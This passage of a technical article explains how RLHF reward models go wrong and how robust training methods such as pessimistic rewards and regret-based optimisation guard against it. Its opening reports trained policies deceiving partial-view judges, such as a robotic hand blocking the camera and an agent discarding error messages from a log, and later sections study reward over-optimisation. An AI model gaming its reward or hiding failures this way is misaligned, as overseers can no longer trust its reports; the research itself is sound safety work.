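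A policy can also exploit judges who see only part of an outcome. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object by people judging flat images of it. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an agent runs commands on a computer and the judge reads only the log. If the judge thinks hidden errors are unlikely, training favours a command that discards the error messages. If the judge is too suspicious, the agent instead fills the log with details the judge doesn't want, to prove that it succeeded.

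Disagreement is harder to classify because there may be no single true reward. Suppose 60% of judges prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one with probability 0.9, and the other 40% do so with probability 0.1. The judges as a whole choose the blunt answer 58% of the time, so the fitted difference in reward is 0.32. This matches neither group, since the difference is 2.2 for the first and −2.2 for the second. If the judges also differ from the users, the learned reward misstates the users' average preference too. Casper and colleagues report that about half of the people who labelled data for an early OpenAI system were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and that OpenAI chose labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers.

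A reward model also has to score answers unlike any that people judged. If people preferred longer answers in the data, it may keep scoring longer answers higher, well past the length at which people lose patience. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length.

Finally, deployment changes the environment. New users change the distribution of prompts, and a new tool changes what happens after an action. The learned reward may still be right in these situations, but if no judge has seen anything like them, the new environment also brings extrapolation errors.

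Judges can also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling imperfect people assumes their behaviour stays fixed. If judges learn during data collection, a single fixed error describes their mistakes poorly, even if the true reward stays the same.

### Evidence that training finds the errors

All of this would matter little if trained policies rarely ran into the errors. The classic experiment on this is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller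 models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

The score from the small model kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for picking the best of n answers
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

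where α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, so four times the divergence that gives the best result wipes out the whole gain. For the second curve the factor is about 7.4. The best achievable gold score doesn't depend on how long training lasts, so every fall in the gold score is an equal rise in regret. Gao and colleagues formulated the first curve from data with n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000, and it fitted well.

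Random noise alone does not explain the fall in true reward. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, then any increase in the learned reward raises the true reward by half as much on average, and the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to extrapolation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports the same rise and fall in methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

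More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons, M, they recorded the highest gold score they could reach by picking the best of n answers. The gain grew in proportion to √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for their smallest reward model. log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

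Their explanation is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about the rest. In a simplified model where true rewards are independent and normally distributed, no policy can then expect to do much better than the best of 2M random draws. Going from 1,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit only from 3.9 to 5.2 standard deviations above the average answer. The gain still grew at about the same slow rate when Aouad and colleagues imitated careless judgements by making the labels random, so that 33.6% contradicted the gold model's ranking. Independent mistakes average out, which suggests that an uncertainty set should allow more for shared mistakes than for independent ones.

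Developers usually collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers and refit the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether repeating this for four rounds fixes the problem.

1. The current policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, answered 1,000 instructions twice.
2. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs.
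3. They fitted a new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters.
4. They trained a policy on it for 6,000 steps and scored the results on 2,000 unseen instructions from the same collection.

In the first round, the average gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every variant. Fitting the reward model to all comparisons from every round worked best. For a fixed number of comparisons, repeating some prompts or using each one once made little difference, so the number of labels mattered more than the spread of prompts.

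Average scores also understated the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, they found that the gap between them widened again at high divergence in every round. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, while policies that carried on from an over-optimised one often failed to recover.

### The case for a reward adversary

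In these experiments, the training and test prompts came from the same source, but regret still rose because the learned reward was wrong. A worst case over environments cannot explain this rise. It is defined with the learned reward taken as correct, and under a correct reward, a policy that scores higher on the same prompts has lower regret.

Errors shared across tasks strengthen the case for considering adversarial reward functions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if rewards are wrong in the same way across many tasks, training reinforces a goal that matches the mistake. If human judges often reward false claims they believe, a policy may learn to be convincing instead of truthful. Changing the tasks would not reveal this if the judges kept the same beliefs.

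A worst-case opponent can be a reasonable model of labellers' mistakes even though labellers are not malicious, because optimisation selects for those mistakes. Suppose a system generates 100 answers whose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward adds independent noise with the same standard deviation. The noise averages zero over all the answers, but it averages +1.77 in the answer with the highest learned reward, because overrated answers are more likely to rank first.

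This reply justifies only some of the pessimism. The chosen answer's true reward also averages 1.77, and the best answer's averages 2.51, so the expected regret is 0.74. The largest error among 100 answers is typically about 2.7, so the bound of twice the largest error would allow a regret of about 5.4. The bound is higher because it allows an adversary to place errors where they cause the most regret, whereas selection only finds errors that are already there. The worst-case figure is still safer if the errors are systematic or the search is much more thorough than picking from 100 answers.

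Human comparisons limit which reward functions the adversary can choose. This answers another objection, based on a proof by Everitt and colleagues, that an unrestricted reward adversary makes every bound vacuous. Suppose 730 of 1,000 labellers prefer the first of two answers. The share in the whole population is then very probably between 70% and 76%, which puts the difference in reward between 0.86 and 1.14. Every reward function in this range favours the first answer, so choosing it has no regret.

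But this restriction holds only if the labellers are right on average. If they may share a bias of up to 1.5 in favour of the first answer because of its confident tone, the true difference could be as low as −0.64. More labels limit only the statistical error, so limiting the bias requires another method, such as asking a few experts who have time to check the answers.

The experiments are also weaker evidence than they look. They used a fixed source of prompts, so they could only reveal errors in the reward, not how much damage a change of environment would do. The gold model also scored answers consistently, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. Repeated rounds worked for Wolf and colleagues partly because the gold model could score every new answer correctly.

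### The case for an environment adversary

A computer can check the outcomes of some tasks, such as whether a program passes its tests or an agent reaches the goal in a maze. If the check is thorough, an adversary has little freedom to choose the reward function, and the main danger is that a policy that works in ordinary situations fails in a rare one. Searching for situations with high regret can find such failures.

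Differences between training conversations and those with real users are another reason to worry about adversarial environments. Casper and colleagues note that the conversations people produce for training may not match any particular distribution well. A reward model can be accurate on those conversations even if the policy is used in quite different ones after release.

The search for a worst-case prompt also produces a concrete example that people can judge. They can read the system's answer to the prompt and say whether it is acceptable, whereas a worst-case reward function over thousands of situations is hard to inspect.

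New situations expose reward errors, but training in them has that advantage only if the person judging recognises the right behaviour there. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. If people who miss this many errors label the hardest prompts a search can find, the reward on those prompts will be less reliable than the guarantees for environment adversaries require.

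Giving judges more information can sometimes solve this, for example by showing them the robotic hand from several angles, or the error messages as well as the log. Van Roy describes a more basic difficulty. People may think about a situation in different terms from the agent's, so the learner has to discover which features they have in mind as well as how they value them.

### When the prompts are hostile and the reward is wrong

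The two kinds of error can be much worse together. Consider a language model that answers single prompts. Let w(x) be the range of the learned reward's error at prompt x, meaning the largest error minus the smallest over all possible answers. A policy that always picks the answer with the highest learned reward loses at most w(x) at that prompt. If the prompts follow a known distribution ρ,

regret ≤ Σ ρ(x) · w(x), summed over all prompts x.

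Suppose the range is 0.1 for 99% of prompts and 2 for the other 1%. If the reward is uncertain but the prompts are the usual ones, regret is at most 0.119. If an adversary chooses the prompts but the reward is trusted, regret is zero, because the policy picks the best answer to every prompt. If the adversary chooses the prompts and the reward is also uncertain, regret can be as high as 2. A developer who checked each adversary alone and added the two bounds would get only 0.119, far below the possible regret.

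In the delivery problem, by contrast, allowing both errors together raised the minimax regret only from 0.196 to 0.202. The errors compound when a change in the environment leads the system to places where the reward is least reliable. Users make such changes deliberately when they look for prompts that defeat a system's safeguards, and a generator makes them automatically when it searches for high regret under the learned reward.

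Sequential tasks can show the same effect without any hostile user. In the example of Marklund and colleagues, suppose again that M is 20 and the learned reward gives the intermediate state 1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying there beats returning to the goal only if ε is below 1/19, or about 5.3%. If ε is 10%, training on the wrong reward produces the best policy, and a test would find no regret. If developers reuse the same reward model to train an agent where ε is 4%, the agent stays in the intermediate state and earns 1.7 less per step than the best policy.

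The reward error is identical in both cases. Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to it: states with high reward are hard to visit often, and states that are valuable only as a step towards something else are easy to stay in. They prove the result only for this example but expect it to apply more widely. In another of their examples, an AI therapist might keep a patient practising short exercises because each one earns reward, whereas a cured patient stops coming. An analyst who sees both properties should include the environment in the uncertainty set, even if the evidence so far suggests errors only in the reward.

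### Two diagnostic tests

The first test keeps the environment fixed and replaces the reward model or the judges. The developer takes several policies, such as the fully trained one, an earlier checkpoint and the starting model, and collects their answers to the same prompts. Different scorers then rate the answers. These should include a second reward model, fitted to new comparisons from the same kind of judges, and a group of better-informed people who can run the code or check the sources.

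If the second reward model ranks the policies differently from the first, the likely causes are too few comparisons or extrapolation. If both models agree but the informed judges disagree with them, the ordinary judges probably share a mistake. Agreement between two reward models is weak evidence by itself, because models fitted to similar data may extrapolate in the same way.

The second test keeps the reward fixed and varies the environment. The same policies get prompts from new users, tasks with new tools, or situations found by a search. A lower score may mean only that the new tasks are harder, so the comparison should include at least one policy trained for the new environment.

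Both tests can miss regret, because there may be a better policy than any they compare. They are also no more reliable than their most trusted judge. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates errors caused by the limits of human judgement from errors in how the reward model generalises. Its open problems include finding measures that reveal disagreement between a reward model and held-out evaluations.

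### From test results to an uncertainty set

1. List the errors that could affect the task and remove those that it rules out. A program with thorough automatic tests, for instance, leaves little room for disagreement among judges.
2. Run both tests on what the trained policy does, since the original data may have a poor coverage ratio for that policy. Then change the reward and the environment together.
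3. If only replacing the reward produces regret, use a reward adversary. Describe any shared bias by a single unknown number instead of letting it vary from prompt to prompt.
4. If only varying the environment produces regret, and informed judges confirm the reward there, use an environment adversary.
5. If changing both produces more regret than either change alone, use a set of pairs, each with a reward function and an environment.
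6. If nothing produces regret, a bound based on the statistical error may be enough, as long as the system stays within the situations tested.

The following results are invented. A company has trained an assistant to answer technical questions and is about to give it new tools. It compares the fully trained policy with an early checkpoint and the starting model. The figures are average gains in reward over the starting model. All scorers use the Bradley–Terry scale, so a gain of 1 means a scorer would prefer the new answer about 73% of the time. Regret is the gap between a policy's gain and the highest gain among the three.

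| Tasks | Scorer | Gain, full training | Gain, early checkpoint | Regret, full training | Regret, early checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | learned reward | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Usual | second reward model | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Usual | experts | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| New users | learned reward | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.25 |
| New tools | learned reward | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| New tools | experts | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

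The second reward model agrees with the first, so a shortage of comparisons is probably not the main problem. The experts disagree with both, which suggests that the ordinary judges share a bias. Varying the environment under the learned reward gives the fully trained policy a regret of at most 0.1. If that figure comes from 1,000 prompts and the difference between the two policies' answers has a standard deviation of 2, its standard error is 0.06, so the regret could well be due to chance. But when the tools and the scorer both change, the fully trained policy's regret is 0.9, far more than the 0.4 and 0.1 from changing them separately.

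If the company considered only an environment adversary, it would compare the three rows scored by the learned reward. The worst regret in those rows is 0.1 for the fully trained policy and 0.3 for the checkpoint, so the company would release the fully trained policy. With a reward adversary on the usual tasks, the worst regret is 0.4 for the fully trained policy and 0.3 for the checkpoint, so the company would release the checkpoint instead. Over the joint set, the checkpoint's advantage is much larger, with a worst regret of 0.3 against 0.9 for the fully trained policy. The starting model is never the best choice, since its regret reaches 1.0.

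To turn the results into an uncertainty set, let b be the strength of the ordinary judges' bias, with b = 0 if the learned reward is right and b = 1 if the experts are right. If the true reward changes linearly between the two, the gains on the usual tasks are 1 − 0.8b for the fully trained policy and 0.7 − 0.1b for the checkpoint, which are equal at b ≈ 0.43. The checkpoint has a regret of 0.3 only if the experts are wrong and the ordinary judges are right.

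With the new tools, the checkpoint is better for every b between 0 and 1, so the company should use the joint set and release the checkpoint with the tools. If it also wants to keep the fully trained policy for the usual tasks, it only needs to know whether b is below 0.43. Experts should therefore next judge the pairs of answers on which the two policies differ most.

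## Training a language model against a worst-case reward

After choosing a reward adversary, a developer must decide how far the true reward may be from the learned one, and whether to train the policy to maximize its worst-case return or minimize its worst-case regret. A language model can give too many answers to list, and every practical method approximates part of the exact problem, so the trained policy also needs checking.

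Most methods so far protect worst-case return, which this literature calls worst-case value. They differ mainly in how they limit the adversary.

### Letting the comparisons limit the adversary

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, let the adversary choose any reward function in a broad class, but at a price for contradicting the labellers. For a given policy, the adversary minimises

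η · [policy's average reward − baseline's average reward] + L(r),

where L(r) is the average loss on the recorded comparisons, the same loss that developers minimise when they fit a reward model. The baseline is a fixed set of answers, usually the preferred ones in the data, and subtracting its reward removes the free constant for each prompt. Training looks for the policy that makes this minimum as high as possible, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The number η sets the size of the uncertainty set, since a larger η makes it cheaper to contradict the labellers.

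Suppose all the comparisons concern two answers and 73% of labellers prefer the first, so the fitted difference in reward is 1. The policy gives the first answer and the baseline gives the second. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the adversary lowers the implied preference by exactly η. With η = 0.05, the preference falls from 73% to 68% and the difference in reward falls to 0.75. If only a tenth of the comparisons concern this pair, the penalty for contradicting them is a tenth as large, so the preference falls to 23% and the difference to −1.2. If nobody compared the pair, the adversary can lower the difference as far as the class of reward functions allows.

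The guarantee depends on coverage in the same way. Liu, Lu and colleagues bound the trained policy's shortfall against any target policy by a quantity proportional to

(1 + eᴿ)² · (C² + 1) / √N,

plus a smaller term for the target's distance from the starting model. N is the number of comparisons and rewards lie between 0 and R. To find C, take a candidate reward function's average error in comparing the target's answers with the baseline's, and divide it by the candidate's root-mean-square error on the pairs that labellers compared. C is the largest such ratio over all candidates. It must be finite for the target, but not for the trained policy, so the data only need to cover good behaviour.

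The constants make the bound too large to be useful numerically. With R = 1, C = 2, 60,000 comparisons and a factor of 5 for the size of the reward class (generous for a neural network), the main term is about 0.86, and the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway. Raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies the main term by about 1,600.

The guarantee from Liu, Lu and colleagues also covers limited changes in the environment. If no prompt becomes more than three times as frequent after deployment, the bound for the optimal target at most triples. The guarantee does not cover entirely new prompts.

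Searching for the worst reward function for every policy would be impractical. But if the class of reward functions is convex, closed and bounded, the developer can pick the reward first and the policy second without changing the solution. For a fixed reward, the best penalised policy has a known formula, so the developer can write the whole problem in terms of the policy. The result is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, plus a term for imitating the baseline's answers.

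A small example shows why the extra term helps. Answers a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain a single comparison, in which a beats b. The DPO loss is lowest whenever b has probability zero, so it is the same for a policy that always gives a and one that gives c half the time. The extra term trains the policy to imitate the preferred answer, so it selects the policy that always gives a.

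Liu, Lu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with and without the imitation term. On 150 unseen prompts, GPT-4 chose the version with the term 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that the term helps. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 questions, the term raised the length-adjusted win rate from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the second.

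### A pessimistic reward model

The penalty for moving away from the starting model remains in that method, and it can exclude good policies that are far away. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, wanted to remove it by making the reward model itself pessimistic. They start from an ordinary learned reward and repeat two steps:

1. The starting model generates 64 answers to each prompt, and the current reward model picks the one with the highest score.
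2. An update lowers the reward of the chosen answers relative to a reference policy's answers, while keeping the loss on the comparisons low.

The procedure minimises [J(πᵣ; r) − J(π_ref; r)] + w · L(r) over reward functions r. Here πᵣ is the policy that picks the best of 64 answers according to r, π_ref is the reference policy, and w sets how heavily the procedure penalises r for contradicting the comparisons. The procedure doesn't need a separate search for the best policy, because no other way of choosing among the 64 answers can score higher under r than πᵣ does.

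The guarantee has the same form as the one above, without the term for distance from the starting model. It applies to the policy that uses the pessimistic reward to pick the best of n answers, and compares it with any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. The theorem does not apply to policies produced by further reinforcement learning, although most of the experiments used them.

In the main experiment, models with 1 billion parameters summarised texts, and a larger language model compared their summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the share of summaries that the larger model preferred to the human version.

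| Reward used in training | With penalty for moving away | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, training ruined the policy under the ordinary reward but not under the pessimistic reward, which is good evidence that the pessimistic reward removed errors the policy would otherwise learn to exploit. But the best result with the pessimistic reward, 40.8%, is barely above the 40.2% for the ordinary reward with the usual penalty. The advantage was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic reward led to a score of 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary reward with the penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

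Xu and colleagues also tested DPO with the imitation term, which did worse than plain DPO on both tasks (34.0% against 38.8% on summaries). The gains that Liu, Lu and colleagues found may therefore not carry over to other models and data.

Other methods apply pessimism at different stages. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each score when choosing among N finished answers. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest of several reward estimates.

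### Worst-case regret near the learned reward

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) train against worst-case regret because they find worst-case value too cautious. They call their method distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO) and the worst-case-value version distributionally robust optimization (DRO).

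Users differ, so their uncertainty set contains probability distributions over reward functions. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how far one must shift the rewards, on average, to turn one into the other. Since expected return is linear in the reward, a policy's return under a distribution depends only on the mean reward. The set therefore reduces to every reward function r that satisfies, at each prompt x,

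Σ |r(x, y) − r̂(x, y)| ≤ δ, summed over all answers y.

The budget δ limits the total error at each prompt, not the error of each answer. If the policy can choose its answers to each prompt separately, the problem can be solved one prompt at a time, because neither the policy's choice nor the adversary's at one prompt restricts what either can do at another.

At a single prompt, let πᵢ be the probability of answer i and r̂ᵢ its learned reward. Raising the reward of answer i by δ raises the best policy's return by δ if that policy always gives answer i. The trained policy gives it only with probability πᵢ, so its return rises by δπᵢ and the gap widens by δ(1 − πᵢ). Spending the budget on lowering another answer j would widen the gap by at most δπⱼ, which is never more. The worst-case regret is therefore

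max over i of [r̂ᵢ + δ(1 − πᵢ)] − Σ πⱼ · r̂ⱼ.

The adversary can always maximize the policy's regret by raising the reward of a single answer, the one with the highest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ. This value is high when the answer has a high learned reward and the policy rarely gives it.

Wang and colleagues minimise this regret by choosing a threshold t and keeping r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ at or below t for every answer. Each answer whose learned reward is above t therefore needs a probability of at least (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ, and any probability left over goes to the answer with the highest learned reward. Lowering t protects against more rivals but moves probability to answers with lower learned rewards. The best threshold is the point where lowering t further would no longer reduce the regret, or where no probability is left. They call this water-filling because more answers receive probability as the budget grows and the threshold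 falls.

### One prompt with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with learned rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and δ = 0.5. If the policy always gives the top answer, the adversary raises the second answer's reward from 0.8 to 1.3, and the policy's regret is 0.30.

For the regret-optimal mix, the threshold is 0.65, because the answers' probabilities then sum to 1. The first answer gets (1.0 − 0.65)/0.5 = 0.7 and the second gets (0.8 − 0.65)/0.5 = 0.3. If the adversary raises the first answer's reward to 1.5, the policy's expected reward is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.29. If it raises the second's to 1.3, the expected reward is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.3 = 1.09. The regret is 0.21 in both cases.

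| Policy | Return under learned reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 70% first, 30% second | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 50% first, 50% second | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

As in the delivery problem, an adversary who chooses at random shows that no policy can do better. If the adversary raises the first answer with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7, every policy has an average regret of at least 0.21.

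Maximising worst-case value gives the 50/50 mix. An adversary who wants to lower the return subtracts 0.5 from the reward of the answer the policy gives most often, so the policy loses 0.5 times its largest probability. Spreading probability evenly reduces this loss, which doesn't depend on which answer ranks higher. The learned rewards matter only for deciding how many answers to include. But an even split gives up too much reward if the first answer is really better. If its true reward is 1.5, the 50/50 policy returns only 1.15, a regret of 0.35.

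Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this advantage. If the learned reward ranks all the answers correctly, the regret rule's mix has a true return at least as high as the mix that maximises worst-case value. The regret rule can do worse when the ranking is wrong. For example, if the true rewards of the first two answers are swapped, its 70/30 mix returns 0.86, while the 50/50 mix returns 0.90.

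The result also depends on how one measures reward errors. Suppose each learned reward may be wrong by up to 0.25, with no limit on the total. The adversary then lowers every answer's reward by 0.25, so every policy loses the same amount and the worst-case-value rule picks the top answer, with a worst-case regret of 0.30. The regret rule still picks 70/30, because Wang and colleagues show that a limit of ε on every answer gives the same regret-optimal policy as a total budget of 2ε. The over-cautious even split therefore comes from combining worst-case value with a total budget, not from worst-case value alone.

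### From the exact solution to a training bonus

Training can't directly adjust the probability of every possible answer, so it samples some answers and changes the model's parameters to make the better ones more likely. Differentiating the regret formula shows that the developer can train as usual after adding a bonus of δ to the learned reward of the answer with the highest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ.

In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives the first answer has r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ equal to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The second answer gets the bonus, which raises its total to 1.3, so training makes it more likely. If the policy overshoots 70/30 and reaches 60/40, the first two values become 0.7 and 0.6, so the bonus goes to the first answer and pushes the policy back.

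With a real language model, the answer that should get the bonus is probably not in the sample. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the bonus among answers in proportion to exp((r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how even the split is. They estimate these shares from a group of 16 sampled answers. This takes very little extra computation, because the model already calculates the probability of each answer it generates.

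The temperature has to suit the scale of the rewards. In the example, when the policy always gives the first answer, the second answer gets 95% of the bonus with τ = 0.1 but only 38% with τ = 2. At τ = 2, the second answer's total of 0.99 remains below the first answer's 1.17, so training never makes the policy hedge.

These approximations weaken the link to a guaranteed bound. Sharing the bonus can change the objective by up to τ · log n, where n is the number of possible answers. For 128-token answers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, log n is about 1,470, so this limit is far above any plausible reward.

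The budget also becomes hard to interpret. Answers to real prompts have tiny probabilities, so Wang and colleagues rescale the probabilities within each group of 16 answers and rescale the budget to match. Their standard fixed budget corresponds to an average error of 2.5 for every possible answer. If no answer scores more than 2.5 below the average, the exact solution for that budget is nearly uniform over all possible strings of text. In that solution, an answer scoring 2.5 above the average would be only twice as likely as an average one. The trained model stays far from this solution because training compares only answers the model is already likely to give. The budget therefore works as a tuning parameter rather than a measured limit on the reward error.

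### Coverage under the two rules

To get guarantees over many prompts, Wang and colleagues limit the average error, ε, weighted by how often each answer appears in the data. They compare the trained policy with the best policy within a set distance of the starting model. That policy may be worse than the best policy overall.

Maximizing worst-case value gives regret of at most 2ε times the best local policy's coverage, which is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under that policy to its share of the data. Minimizing worst-case regret replaces the probability in that ratio with the difference in probability between the best local policy and any local policy that is optimal for some reward function in the set, so probability that both policies assign to the same answer cancels.

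Suppose an answer makes up 1% of the data, the best local policy gives it 55% of the time, and every other local policy gives it at least 50% of the time. With ε = 0.01 and no larger ratio elsewhere, the bound is 2 × 0.01 × 55 = 1.1 for worst-case value and 2 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.1 for worst-case regret.

The bound for regret can also be the larger one. Suppose the best policy always gives an answer that makes up half of the data, so its ratio is 2 and the bound for worst-case value is 0.04. If the errors could make an answer with a 1% share of the data the best one, a policy that always gives that answer counts as a rival, so the relevant ratio for regret is 100 and the bound is 2. Minimising regret means hedging against the chance that a poorly covered answer is excellent, whereas maximising worst-case value means avoiding that answer. Regret is therefore a more natural choice if the policy stays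 with answers that the data cover well.

### The benchmark

Wang and colleagues compared the methods by training a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to answer prompts from a public set of conversations. A reward model with about 184 million parameters supplied the learned reward. A larger reward model served as the gold model, and the policy never trained on its scores. The two reward models scored the same answer higher in 85.7% of 5,000 test pairs.

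Each method ran for 300 updates with five random seeds and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The two standard methods were proximal policy optimization (PPO), which reinforces answers that score above a second network's prediction, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reinforces answers that score above their group's average. The table gives each method's highest gain in gold score over the starting model, along with the learned-reward gain and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at that point.

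| Method | Peak gold gain | Learned-reward gain | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, shared bonus, changing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| DRRO, whole bonus to one sampled answer | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Five reward models, with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Five reward models, averaged | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
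| Worst-case value (DRO) | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

DRRO clearly outperformed DRO, although both had the same budget information. Its advantage over GRPO was smaller, at 0.16. If the gold scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, that difference means the DRRO answer would win about 54% of comparisons under the gold model. The version of DRRO that gives the whole bonus to one answer is closest to the exact theory, but it did worse than both standard methods, so the gain over GRPO depends on the approximations as well as on the choice of regret.

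The methods had similar results with a reward model that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, as one would expect when there is little reward error to guard against. They differed more with a weaker one that agreed on 73.6%.

The gold model is not an independent measure of what people want, because it also labelled the 20,000 pairs used to fine-tune the learned reward, helped to set the initial budget, and scored the validation answers that Wang and colleagues used to choose other settings. If it shares a mistake with the learned reward, such as a preference for confident answers, no method loses points for exploiting that mistake. Evidence of this would be a policy whose gold score improves while its ratings from people who have time to check its answers do not.

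The design also limits what a developer can infer. PPO and GRPO ran without the usual divergence penalty, a penalty that made a very large difference in the tests by Xu and colleagues. And the table shows each method at its best point in training, which a developer can't identify without a gold model.

### Choosing the size of the reward set

The three-answer example shows how the budget changes the policy. In the table, "loss" is the regret if the learned reward is exactly right.

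| Budget δ | Regret-optimal mix | Guaranteed regret | Loss | Worst-case-value mix | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100/0/0 | 0 | 0 | 100/0/0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 90/10/0 | 0.045 | 0.02 | 50/50/0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 70/30/0 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 50/50/0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 60/40/0 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 50/50/0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 50/40/10 | 1.16 | 0.16 | 33/33/33 | 0.33 |

Below a budget of 0.2, the adversary can't change which answer is best, so both rules choose the answer with the highest learned reward. The guarantee of zero regret doesn't hold if the true error is larger. For example, if the first answer is really worth 0.5, the policy with δ = 0.1 has a regret of 0.3. In training, a budget that is too small looks like ordinary over-optimisation: the learned reward keeps rising, but careful judges start to prefer an earlier checkpoint.

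If the budget is too large, the policy gives weak answers more often and the guarantee becomes useless. At δ = 2 the guaranteed regret is 1.16, which is more than the 0.8 difference between the learned rewards. A developer would see lower scores from both the learned reward and careful judges, and answers that vary more than their quality justifies.

A fixed budget can be too large early in training and too small later, because training moves the policy towards answers where the learned reward is less reliable. Wang and colleagues therefore raise the budget in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. They justify this with an inequality that bounds the new policy's average error using its divergence and the starting model's errors. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers are overrated by 1 and the rest have no error. At a divergence of 0.5, the average error can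 be at most 0.22. This limit rises to 0.58 at a divergence of 2 and to 1 at 4.6, where every answer could be overrated. The best policies in the benchmark had divergences around 30, where the inequality allows almost any average error. The inequality supports increasing the budget but can't determine how fast.

Disagreement among several reward models can set the size for each answer separately. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, consider an adversary who may give some models' scores more weight than others, at a cost of β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The worst case has a simple formula,

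−β · log(average of exp(−r/β)), averaged over the models' scores r.

A very large β gives the average score, and a very small β gives the lowest. If the scores are normally distributed, the result is the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance. Taking the average, taking the minimum and penalising the variance are three common rules, and they correspond to different limits on the same adversary.

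Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 1 and two score it 0, for an average of 0.8. With β = 1, the formula gives 0.70 and the variance penalty gives 0.71. With β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.16, but the variance penalty gives −0.09, which is lower than any model's score. The variance penalty is therefore too pessimistic when a few models disagree strongly with the rest. With only five models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. If all the models share a mistake, they agree, and none of these rules lowers the reward.

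Liu, Sun and Zheng define the range of possible true rewards by their assumed correlation with the learned reward. A lower assumed correlation gives a more cautious policy. In their tests on five simulated control tasks, training against the worst reward in this range gave better worst-case results than penalizing the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

### Errors shared across prompts

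The set used by Wang and colleagues lets the adversary choose errors separately at each prompt, so it fits isolated mistakes better than a shared labeller bias.

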